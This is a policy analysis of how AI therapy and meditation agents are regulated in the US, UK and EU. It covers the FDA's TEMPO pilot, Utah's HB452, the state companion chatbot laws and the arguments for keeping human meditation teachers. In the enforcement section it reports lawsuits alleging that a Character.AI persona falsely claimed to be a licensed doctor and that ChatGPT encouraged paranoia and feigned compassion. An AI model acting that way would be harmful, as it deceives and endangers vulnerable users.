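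Caution seems right for therapy agents, because monitoring conversations after release can add to a trial but is a poor replacement for one. If an agent gives a dangerous reply in 20 of its 100,000 conversations a month, clinicians who review a random 1,000 have about an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. Companies can improve the odds by using software to pick out worrying conversations, but only if the software detects them. Some harm also leaves no trace in the conversation, because the user stops writing.

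Many makers of therapy agents use a larger company's language model and know little about how it was trained. The FDA has therefore suggested a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about its training data, known failures and plans for updates. Device makers could then cite the file in their applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compared this to the maker of a gel capsule telling the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsule. A master file would not authorise the model for any use, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to share this information.

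The paper leaves large gaps. Lenz points out that it does not explain how a maker should set the pass mark for a product whose output varies. Covington notes that it does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, or which products count as medical devices.

### TEMPO and Limbic's Unpacked

While the FDA considers general rules, it has let a few unauthorised products reach patients through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The pilot accompanies ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and pays providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

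FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that a maker can ask the agency for enforcement discretion to supply a device through ACCESS without prior authorisation. The maker must collect data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorisation later. Outside ACCESS, the usual rules apply. Makers can also request discretion over the FDA's rules on informed consent and ethics review for research, which are substantial protections to set aside when the patients are depressed and the product is new. The FDA decides what to waive case by case.

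The FDA plans to take up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine into its digital device pilot. *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) lists four participants as of 21 August 2026. Two of them, SonderMind and Limbic, are in behavioural health.

Limbic's Unpacked is the closest product yet to the committee's hypothetical agent. An AI voice phones Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety at scheduled times and delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in 20-minute sessions. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Unpacked works on a landline, so patients need neither a smartphone nor the internet. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews progress and session content, receives safety alerts in real time and can take over.

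According to MedTech Dive, Unpacked is open only to people who speak English and have a telephone, and it excludes patients with several conditions. SonderMind's smartphone app supplements therapy or medication for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety. It excludes people with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions matter because the TEMPO pilot accepts only devices without the potential for serious risk to patients. A therapy agent can meet that requirement only if the patients at highest risk are excluded and someone notices when an accepted patient's risk rises to that level.

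For Unpacked, that person is a clinician employed by Limbic. The company set up its own medical group to take part in ACCESS, and its chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the number of clinicians is now less of a constraint on the service. Easing that constraint is the purpose of the product, but it also gives each clinician more patients to watch. At the advisory committee, one member asked how to stop companies from using too few people to meet a requirement for human oversight. Chase Chick, who runs an AI company with counsellors on call, replied that rules should require enough licensed staff for the number of users. TEMPO's published terms do not set a ratio of staff to users.

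According to Harper, Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents to the FDA, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026) examines one of these studies, a trial in *Nature Medicine*, but notes that the public record does not show exactly what the FDA reviewed. The pilot should show how often clinicians must step in and how many patients drop out. It may show less about whether patients benefit, because the FDA asks participants for performance goals and a statistical plan but does not mention a control group, and some patients would have recovered anyway.

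### Britain and the European Union

How British law regulates a device also depends on the purpose its maker claims. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) lets makers of most Class I devices declare compliance themselves, but a Class IIa device needs a certificate from an independent body. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic was the first company to obtain Class IIa certification for a mental health AI product.

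The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on what to use but does not authorise devices. Its evidence standards are strictest for products that diagnose or treat. In 2023 NICE recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety for use while their makers gathered more evidence, provided the products had regulatory approval. Under TEMPO, by contrast, Medicare can pay for treatment with a device that the FDA has not authorised.

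Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in Class IIa or higher, and an independent "notified body" must assess it. Therapeutic devices are in Class III, the strictest, if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the patient is managed. An agent that measured a patient's depression each week and changed the treatment to match might fall into that class.

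The AI Act of 2024 adds duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. The Act originally set their start date as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. A separate duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system has a start date of August 2026 and covers chatbots whether or not they are medical devices.

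### When the model changes after approval

Critics object that approval takes months, and language models change faster than that. Zuckerman said it is nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing systems, especially for an understaffed agency.

The FDA's main answer is the predetermined change control plan. A maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a company move to a newer model provided that the agent still escalated at least 99% (a hypothetical figure) of a fixed set of simulated crises. It would not let the company start offering the agent to teenagers.

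Such plans are less useful when someone else changes the model. A company that rents its model may learn of an update only when its agent starts to behave differently. The FDA has asked how makers should detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A maker could insist on a fixed version and repeat its tests every night. But its users would then miss improvements such as OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5.

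Jacobson proposed that developers test their products continuously and that the FDA audit that testing. This seems the most realistic arrangement, provided the auditors can run their own tests. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT asked the FDA to require access for independent researchers, who could simulate a crisis and see how the current version responded. Without such access, the FDA would be relying on the tests the company chose.

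### Makers that change their claims

A company can also avoid device review by making weaker claims about its product. Slingshot AI sells Ash, a chatbot that supports people with stress and relationship problems. Its representative, psychologist Thomas Hull, told the advisory committee that Ash was a low-risk wellness product, a category that the FDA largely leaves alone. Asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, he pointed to repeated notices that Ash can't diagnose and that users must pair it with professional care. These notices don't change what Ash says to a user in crisis. Zuckerman replied in effect that the categories overlap, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

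According to its briefing paper, the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from its maker's words, so a disclaimer does not bind the agency. Crowell & Moring read the discussion paper as a sign that the FDA will look at what a product does as well as its label, and advise companies that have considered themselves exempt to reassess. The FDA could therefore treat an agent that delivered a course of therapy for depression as a device, whatever its maker called it. But it would have to be willing to bring such cases, and the discussion paper does not specify which products would count as devices.

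A company that seeks authorisation has to pay for trials, accept limits on its market and wait, while a competitor with a similar product and vaguer advertising can start selling at once. But Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the committee that insurers tend to cover prescription digital treatments that the FDA has cleared and do not yet cover stand-alone conversational tools. Vaile Wright asked for a public list of cleared products, so that clinicians and patients could tell them from the rest. Insurance coverage and a public list would both reward companies for going through review, though neither would stop people from using a free product that hadn't been reviewed.

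General-purpose assistants are even harder to bring under device authorisation. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the November meeting that it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. If the FDA continued to leave those tools out, it could require years of evidence from a company that built an agent for depression and none from a company whose general-purpose assistant more depressed people already used.

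## The case for leaving wellbeing products open under consumer rules

People who favour consumer rules would let companies sell low-risk wellbeing products without prior approval, much as publishers sell self-help books. They would not put a sleep meditation through a review designed for treatments for major depression. The state would step in if a company lied about its product, misused customers' data or designed the product unsafely.

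### Access to care

Many people in distress never see a clinician. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *The AI Chatbot Is In* (2025) puts the number of US adults with a mental illness at 57.8 million, many of whom can't get good treatment. Grow Therapy (2026) estimates that 120 million people live in areas with too few mental health providers. Both sources have a commercial interest, since the first is a law firm that advises device makers and the second is a therapy company. But few people in this debate deny the shortage.

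Some of these people need only modest help. Someone lying awake before a job interview may benefit from ten minutes of slow breathing, and would not book a therapist for it. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026) lists low cost, constant availability, less stigma and early support for mild to moderate symptoms among the advantages of chatbots. OPEN MINDS's *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice* describes a US survey in which 92.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. But people can like advice that does them no good, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) cautions that much of what is known about these conversations comes from short studies or company disclosures.

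Supporters also argue that strict approval could make people less safe. The FDA had authorised no chatbots for mental health care as of November 2026, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing by Congress's audit office. If every chatbot built for emotional support needed authorisation, all of them would have to leave the US market at once, but their users could still turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

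No one knows how many of them would turn to it. Legislators could also require approval for open-ended conversations with distressed people while leaving recordings and breathing exercises alone, so the access argument is much stronger for simple products than for therapy agents. The law firm AGG read all 116 public comments sent to the FDA's advisory committee and describes a similar division in *Paranoid Android*. Some developers wanted the FDA to separate wellness tools from tools that make clinical claims, while other commenters argued that any system that discusses depression or anxiety must reliably recognise suicidal thoughts.

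### The FDA's general wellness policy

The US already does not apply medical device rules to many wellbeing products. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and its purpose is unrelated to disease. FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Under the guidance, the FDA also does not intend to enforce its device rules against a product that may legally be a device if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk.

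A maker can meet the first condition by claiming that its product improves relaxation, sleep, concentration or self-esteem, without mentioning a disease. It can also claim that a healthy habit "may help living well with" a chronic condition, if medical opinion generally accepts the link. The FDA's examples include an app that teaches breathing and relaxation skills to people with migraine, and one that tracks sleep, work and exercise for people with anxiety. A claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" falls outside the policy.

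A product fails the second condition if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses an intervention or technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers and electrical stimulation to improve memory. Guided meditation has none of these features, and its sellers usually promise calm or better sleep, so it normally meets both conditions. None of the FDA's examples concerns harm from words, although a conversation could in principle count as a risky "intervention". The FDA also warns in the guidance that a product's inclusion under the policy does not show that it is safe or effective.

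The FDA's 2026 revision of its general wellness guidance mainly helped makers of wearables, for example by letting some watches estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes more flexibility in some areas but no wholesale change. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of new ambiguities.

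In a passage about sensors, the guidance disqualifies products whose advertising, interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases or prompts for specific clinical action. How far this rule extends is unclear, because the same guidance lets makers mention migraine and anxiety. If it applies to chatbot conversations, a meditation agent could break it by telling one user that she seemed to have panic disorder, and no maker can promise that a language model will never do that. Read literally, the rule could also count against an app that sent a suicidal user to an emergency department, though the FDA is unlikely to want that result.

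### One meditation agent, three claims

Suppose a company builds a meditation agent that asks how the user feels, then generates a ten-minute session of breathing and attention exercises. The company is considering three slogans.

| Slogan | FDA rules | State laws on AI therapy |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you relax" | Not a medical device | Probably allowed, though Illinois defines therapy very widely |
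| "Treats anxiety disorder" | A medical device, which would normally need FDA review before sale | Illegal in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts the treatment |
| "Your therapist" | Probably a medical device, because the slogan implies treatment | Illegal in Illinois and Nevada, and probably in Tennessee |

The company could even keep the word "anxiety" in its advertising without FDA review, if it advertised relaxation skills that may help people live well with anxiety.

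The same software, with the same sessions, can be sold as a treatment for anxiety or as a way to relax. The marketing claim still matters, because people who expect treatment may put off seeing a clinician. But a person with severe anxiety may also choose the "relax" version because it is free, and a regulator can then infer little about the risk from the marketing claim.

### Utah's House Bill 452

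Utah chose consumer rules over a ban on AI therapy. House Bill 452 took effect on 7 May 2025, and Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) contains its protections for users. They apply to a "mental health chatbot", which uses generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. A chatbot meets the definition only if the company also claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Because a reasonable person's belief is enough, a company can't escape the law just by adding a disclaimer.

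Programs that offer only scripted output, such as guided meditations, fall outside the definition. The hypothetical meditation agent writes its own sessions, so it would not qualify for this exemption. But the law would cover it only if its conversations resembled therapy and people could reasonably expect it to help with a mental health condition.

The chatbot must tell users that it is AI before they first use it, whenever they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. Someone who used it every night might see the notice only once.

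The company may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or anything they type. It may, however, pass health information to a healthcare provider with the user's consent, to the user's health plan at the user's request, or to a contractor that needs it to keep the chatbot working. AGG points out that the FDA does not regulate privacy, so authorising the chatbot as a device would not by itself give users this protection.

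The chatbot may promote a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The company may not use what people type to choose or tailor advertisements. If a man writes that he can't sleep, for example, the company can't use that to show him an advertisement for sleeping pills. But it may use his messages to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself, so an offer of the paid version could appear just after he describes a bad night.

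Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation. It can also ask a court to make the company give up money it earned by breaking the law, and the court can pay that money to injured users.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) also gives a defence to a company accused of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law if the company wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state and was following it at the time. The company must also keep records of the underlying model, the training data, its handling of users' data and its continuing safety work.

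The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can't do, and describe 15 kinds of procedure. Licensed therapists must take part in development and review. The company must give users a way to report harmful conversations, respond in real time to acute danger, and put users' safety ahead of profit and engagement. It must also test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure its output "poses no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist.

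That last requirement is demanding, because a company would first need to know how often ordinary therapy harms people. But under the bill, the state does not have to approve the policy before the chatbot goes on sale. A company has to prove that it followed the policy only if it needs the defence, and the defence does not protect it from a lawsuit by an injured user. Filing is also voluntary, so a company willing to risk a licensing case can skip it.

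### Companion chatbot laws

Utah's law does not cover chatbots that nobody would expect to help with a mental health condition, but companion chatbot laws cover some of them. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both laws define an AI companion as a system that simulates a continuous human-like relationship by asking for and remembering past details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

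According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), New York requires operators to regularly tell users that they are talking to AI, have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services. California also requires disclosure and a safety protocol, and adds audits and protections for minors. California's law lets injured people sue, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

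California and New York both passed stricter rules for children in autumn 2026. California will require developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York's law, signed on 28 October, bans 12 categories of unsafe feature for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. It prohibits chatbots from pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm when talking with children, and requires operators to check users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

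*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. Three of the laws were in force, and nine were due to take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted 12 enacted in 2026 alone, probably because it defined the category differently. Tobey, Carr and Atleson also counted at least eight separate laws on mental health chatbots, including Utah's.

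All 12 laws on the list require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Oregon's also requires operators to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. MultiState reports that some states require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI, far more often than Utah does.

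State chatbot laws differ most in which products they cover. According to Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. That wording probably includes ChatGPT, which is hard to regulate under licensing laws or device rules.

### Action against false claims

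Officials can also challenge deceptive claims under general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional, as Techdirt's opinion article *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes. A company that compared its chatbot with a human therapist without evidence could face a similar case. The FTC has also ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they assess their products' effects on children and teenagers, according to Feiner's *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots’ impact*. But Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the agency rescinded a policy requiring health apps to warn users about breaches of their medical data.

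States have dealt with therapeutic claims more directly. In August 2025 Texas began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025). In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot character named "Emilie". The state alleges that when an investigator described feeling sad and empty, Emilie offered to book an assessment, claimed to be a licensed doctor and supplied a fake Pennsylvania licence number (Michigan Public, 2026). Pennsylvania is relying on its medical licensing law, according to the Commonwealth's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, so the case bears on both the licensing position and the consumer one. Kentucky has brought a separate action accusing the company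 of exposing minors to harm in breach of consumer law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. These cases start only after the alleged harm, but they can be expensive. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its social media platforms.

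The US Constitution may also limit consumer law. Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a chatbot says. He was attacking a July 2026 FTC proposal to treat undisclosed steering of a model's answers as likely false advertising. If courts accepted his argument, a state could probably still punish a company for a false claim to hold a medical licence, but might struggle to regulate how its chatbot comforts someone.

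### Labels and actual use

Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), who work with the research institute Data & Society, raise the main objection to this position in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*. They found that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them, and argue that many developers deliberately present such products as wellness or companionship to avoid device rules. In their view, the wellness label no longer matches the risk if a chatbot simulates a clinician or delivers structured psychotherapy. This objection is a serious problem for the FDA's wellness policy, which depends heavily on makers' claims, but a smaller one for Utah's law, which also considers what a reasonable person would believe.

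Supporters of consumer rules can reply that regulators could base a product's rules on how people use it. If many people used a general-purpose assistant for therapy, its maker would take on extra duties even if it had never advertised therapy. For example, the maker might have to test how the assistant handles long conversations with distressed users, or pay for an outside audit.

Regulators would then need to measure that use, which is difficult. Surveys give different answers. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 22% of adults have used chatbots for mental health advice, while KFF found that 16% had done so in the past year. Companies have better data, but software that classifies conversations makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations are about mental health, and the software classifies 95% of both kinds of conversation correctly.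 It will find 19 of the 20 but wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so the company would report 6.8% when the true share was 2%.

Regulators would also have to choose a threshold. A rule for products where more than 5% of conversations are about mental health could cover a journaling app with 50 users and miss ChatGPT, even if millions of people used ChatGPT for therapy. A rule based on the number of users would cover ChatGPT but could miss a small and dangerous app. Companies would have a reason to undercount under either rule. Stanford SPIRALS recommends that developers report on performance and safety and give outside auditors access to their models. But to check how much people use a product for mental health, auditors would need to see real conversations, which are among the most private records a company holds.

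Legislators can avoid the measurement problem by giving every public chatbot the same basic duties, as the broad companion laws do. But duties light enough for a homework helper may do little for someone who has used ChatGPT as a therapist every night for six months.

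## The case for keeping a human teacher in contemplative practice

Most meditation products fall outside the rules described so far, which exempt general wellness products, scripted meditations and religious counselling. People who want to keep a human teacher in contemplative practice (meditation and related ways of training attention, many of them religious in origin) think these rules fail to address a danger. A meditator can follow sound instructions for a practice that suits most people and still end up panicking or unable to sleep.

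Suppose a woman takes up meditation to cope with stress at work. In her third week she tells her teacher that watching her breath makes her heart race and that her body no longer feels like her own. The teacher can ask when this began, have her open her eyes and listen to the sounds in the room, cut her sessions to five minutes or tell her to stop. The teacher can also help her make sense of the experience, which she might otherwise take for a breakthrough or the start of an illness. A doctor could treat the panic but may know little about the practice that preceded it. A regulator who had approved the meditation script could not know how she reacted to it.

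Clinical rules cover the interpretation of such experiences less than any other part of a teacher's work. Willoughby Britton, a psychologist at Brown University who studies meditators' difficulties, discussed it in *A Place to Land*, an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle. Her interviewer pointed out that Zen Buddhists speak of "meditation sickness", that Tibetan communities often blame an imbalance of the elements, and that some Buddhists regard distress as a necessary stage of the path. Britton gave the example of a meditator flooded with traumatic memories, who may be told that the practice is purifying the trauma and that she should carry on, when she is becoming very unstable. Wood, Kock and colleagues (2026) note in *Intense Meditation-Related Experiences (IMREs) and Perceived Impacts on Self and Worldview* that the meaning and emotional impact of an intense experience can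 change a great deal as the meditator reflects on it. If so, whoever explains the experience can make it better or worse.

Buddhist traditions assume that students have an experienced teacher. Religion Unplugged's *Mindfulness And The Challenge Of Its Buddhist Roots* describes training, often within a community, that usually starts with ethical conduct, moves on to concentration and only then aims at deeper understanding. Modern mindfulness, by contrast, is often sold as something people can learn alone.

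### What a competent teacher does

A teacher's work starts with screening, before the first session. Oxford Mindfulness' *Guiding Ethical Principles* (2025) tells teachers to assess the needs and expectations of everyone who wants to join, and to accept only people who are likely to benefit, after considering and reducing any potential harm. Brown University's *Toolbox Contents* (2023) lists the materials in the Meditation Safety Toolbox, which include screening templates, a checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder, exclusion criteria for two standard mindfulness courses and plans for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an applicant mentioned a recent assault, a teacher might ask whether she had a therapist, offer to meet her privately or suggest that she wait.

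Applicants also need to know the risks. Brown University's *Mindfulness disclosure* warns that the university's courses carry "a risk of physical or mental injury" and makes participants responsible for deciding whether they are fit to take part. The warning is honest, but a beginner is badly placed to judge their own fitness alone.

The teacher then helps the student choose a method. Britton described a 2018 study by Thomas Anderson and Norman Farb in which people tried the breath, a mantra and a simple mental image as anchors, or objects of attention. They rated the anchors and then meditated for ten minutes with each. Their heart rates were lower with the anchor they preferred and rose with one they didn't prefer. An app could offer the same options, so this step does not obviously need a human. But Britton added that meditators don't always realise they have a choice, particularly if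 they have mostly adopted other people's views of what practice should be.

During the course, the teacher watches for trouble. Britton founded Cheetah House, a nonprofit organisation that helps meditators in distress. Most of the people she sees have symptoms such as anxiety, panic, insomnia and involuntary movements. Fewer feel cut off from their experience, and one or two a month have symptoms of mania or psychosis. In the standard courses, teachers have a regular chance to catch such problems early, because each practice leads into a conversation about the thoughts, emotions and sensations that people noticed. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2019) calls this conversation "inquiry". A teacher in the room can also see someone trembling or staring blankly. An agent that communicates by text has only the user's account, and people who feel cut off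 from their experience often can't reach their emotions well enough to describe them.

Teachers disagree about when to step in, although those Britton's team interviewed generally thought a meditator who stopped eating needed help. They gave most weight to how long the difficulty lasted, how much it distressed the person and whether it interfered with daily life. A useful clue is whether the symptoms grow with more practice and fade with less.

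If the practice seems to be causing trouble, the teacher changes it. Trauma-sensitive teachers recognise that some people in a group may have lived through violence or abuse, and that turning their attention inward can bring the experience back. The teacher might let people keep their eyes open, attend to sounds instead of the body, move around or leave out an exercise without explaining why. Cheetah House's *First Do No Harm 1.0*, a course for teachers, covers how to recognise dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or the world) and which changes to make in response.

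Trainers in South Africa have gone further, because trauma is so common in the communities where their graduates work. *A rationale and framework for sharing mindfulness in trauma-dense communities* describes a curriculum that combines brief, trauma-sensitive practices with techniques for calming the nervous system. *Context sensitive mindfulness* compares the lessons of such training with a widely used set of criteria for assessing teachers, which covers six areas, including relational skills, guiding practices and looking after the group. The paper adds "regulation", the ability to settle one's own arousal, which it suggests people develop partly by settling together with others. If that is right, a calm teacher is part of the method, and an AI agent that gives the same instructions leaves that part out.

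Finally, a teacher has to recognise when a problem is beyond a teacher's skill. Oxford Mindfulness tells teachers to act promptly if anyone's wellbeing suffers, and to consult or refer where appropriate. The *Ethical Principles and Professional Conduct Framework* of the British Association of Mindfulness-Based Approaches (BAMBA) similarly requires members to seek supervision, consultation or referral when a participant's needs exceed their competence. It also forbids them to foster inappropriate dependency, a rule that would conflict with the financial interests of a company that earns more the longer people use its app.

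In its *Good Practice Guidelines for Teaching Mindfulness-Based Courses* (2023), BAMBA expects teachers to have at least 12 months of teacher training, a daily personal practice, yearly retreats and regular supervision, in which an experienced colleague gives feedback on their teaching. Teachers of clinical groups need clinical training too. But these rules are for BAMBA's own members and for secular courses, typically eight weeks long, so a retreat leader who never joined hasn't agreed to follow them. There is also little evidence on how much the training helps. *Impact of Mindfulness-Based Teacher Training on MBSR Participant Well-Being Outcomes* (Ruijgrok-Lupton, Crane and Dorjee, 2018) found that studies of the question were scarce.

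### Teachers who make things worse

The best evidence that teachers matter also shows that some do damage. It comes from a project in which Britton, Jared Lindahl and collaborators conducted more than 100 interviews with Western Buddhist meditators and teachers, as described in Cheetah House's *The Varieties of Contemplative Experience (VCE) Study*. One of the resulting papers, *The Teacher Matters* (2025), examines how teachers affected meditators who ran into difficulties. According to Britton, the meditators rated teachers as both the most helpful and the most harmful influence on their ability to overcome them.

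The helpful teachers were warm, empathetic and available. The harmful ones dismissed the problem, blamed the student or gave stock replies such as "keep sitting" and "just observe". Others were hard to reach, didn't check in or knew nothing about this kind of difficulty. Students also did better when they and their teacher shared an understanding of authority, gender equality and the purpose of practice.

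These are the recollections of people who had already had a bad time, and someone who never recovered may judge a teacher too harshly. Britton also has a stake, since Cheetah House offers courses and consultations to teachers. But other research supports the same conclusion. Britton led a study of mindfulness programmes in which the instructor and the group often had more effect than the type or amount of meditation (Brown University, 2021). In another study she described to Tricycle, relationships with teachers and fellow meditators predicted both improvement and deterioration in mental health better than the practice itself did. Cause could run in either direction, because people who are getting better may find it easier to get on with their teacher.

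None of this research compared teachers with software, but the list of helpful qualities poses a problem for the view that the teacher must be human. A language model is available at any hour and can sound warm every time. It could easily do better than a retreat leader who tells a terrified student to keep meditating. But it may fail to recognize that something is wrong, or to say so when the user is thrilled by what is happening. If a reply confirms a user's spiritual delusion, a warm tone could make it more harmful than a cold one would.

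Evidence on meditating without a teacher is indirect. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* cites a survey of 342 meditators in which unwanted effects were more likely when people practised alone than in a group. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, the plan for a longitudinal study of meditators, mentions some evidence that adverse effects are more common after the initial instruction, when people usually have less support. Both findings fit the case for a teacher, but a group is not the same as a teacher, and people who have finished a course have also been meditating for longer. Many of the worst cases that reach Cheetah House began on retreats, where people tend to have teachers close by but also meditate far more than usual.

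### Apps that already teach without a teacher

One objection to requiring a teacher is that people have long learned meditation without one, from books, cassettes and, more recently, apps. A course like the one BAMBA describes takes eight weeks, with 30 to 45 minutes of daily practice at home, and many people who want ten quiet minutes before bed would never sign up for it. If the law required a teacher for every meditation, most of them would not meditate.

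Supporters can accept this for recordings and still object to agents. Suppose a man listening to a recording loses the sense of where his hands are and becomes frightened. He knows the recording can't hear him, so he has to decide for himself whether to stop or ask someone. If he is using a meditation agent, he can ask the agent. Whether it tells him to relax into the feeling or to open his eyes and stand up, it has interpreted his experience and told him what to do about it. The agent is then doing a teacher's job, and it seems reasonable to expect of it some of what BAMBA expects of a teacher.

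In *Why AI eyes-open meditation apps could do more harm than good*, Palmer-Cooper, Ainsworth and Seneviratne make a related complaint about apps that teach people to meditate with their eyes open, even on a bus or in a meeting. They quote a Buddhist monk's warning that beginners could dissociate in a busy place, and argue that the practice could harm users without a trained person to guide them away from negative states. They also looked at one such app, Moments of Space, and found no clear explanation of how it or its AI had used Buddhist texts or tested methods. The article is an opinion piece with no data on harm, but its point about sources is fair, since a student can ask who trained a human teacher.

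Still, the argument from the teacher's role supports a standard for agents more clearly than it supports a rule that only humans may teach. Software can ask every user screening questions, offer a choice of anchors for attention, ask about sleep and appetite, and shorten sessions for anyone who reports panic. Many human teachers probably do these things less consistently. The case for a human teacher is strongest when the agent can no longer judge what to do and someone has to take over.

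Providing a human teacher might cost less than the objection suggests. If a hypothetical app had a million active users, and 1% of them needed a half-hour call with a teacher each month, the calls would take 5,000 hours a month. That would require about 42 teachers, each spending 120 hours a month talking to users. A large company could afford this. A small company with the same share of users needing calls would need fewer teachers, but might struggle to have one available at night.

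### Haberlin's rules for dividing the work

Haberlin and colleagues interviewed 14 teachers and clinicians in the United States and proposed a division of labour between AI and humans (*AI and Society*, 2026). They sort the uses of AI into three zones and add a threshold at 6 to 12 months of practice, a separate threshold for crises and a rule that AI should keep to approved content. The proposal is useful because it addresses which tasks AI should do and at what points in a person's practice, whereas much of the debate is about whether to allow AI at all.

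The threshold based on months of practice is the easiest to enforce, but it is perhaps also the hardest to justify. *The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl, Fisher et al., 2017) reports that some meditators had difficulties within their first 50 hours of practice, or while meditating for less than an hour a day. Someone who meditates for 20 minutes a day takes five months to reach 50 hours, while someone on an intensive retreat can reach it within a week. The study sought out people who had had difficulties, so it can't show how common early difficulties are. But it shows that a beginner's first months are not reliably safe, and a rule would be better if it counted hours and retreats as well as months.

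A threshold for crises is easier to justify, since few people would want an agent to handle a psychotic episode alone, but it is hard to decide where a crisis begins. The teachers in Britton's research could not agree on this even with the student in front of them. A developer could turn their criteria into questions and have the agent stop the practice and bring in a human if, for example, a user has hardly slept for three nights or has stopped eating. This would miss users who don't report their lack of sleep because they feel wonderful without it.

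Keeping AI to approved content would prevent an agent from inventing a practice or presenting its own guess as a Buddhist teaching. MindfulAgents already does this in part by using expert templates. But an expert might well approve "just observe", which is standard advice in many meditation courses and also one of the replies that distressed meditators found harmful. Experts would need to approve when an agent may use an instruction as well as its wording, which comes close to asking them to write down a teacher's judgment in advance.

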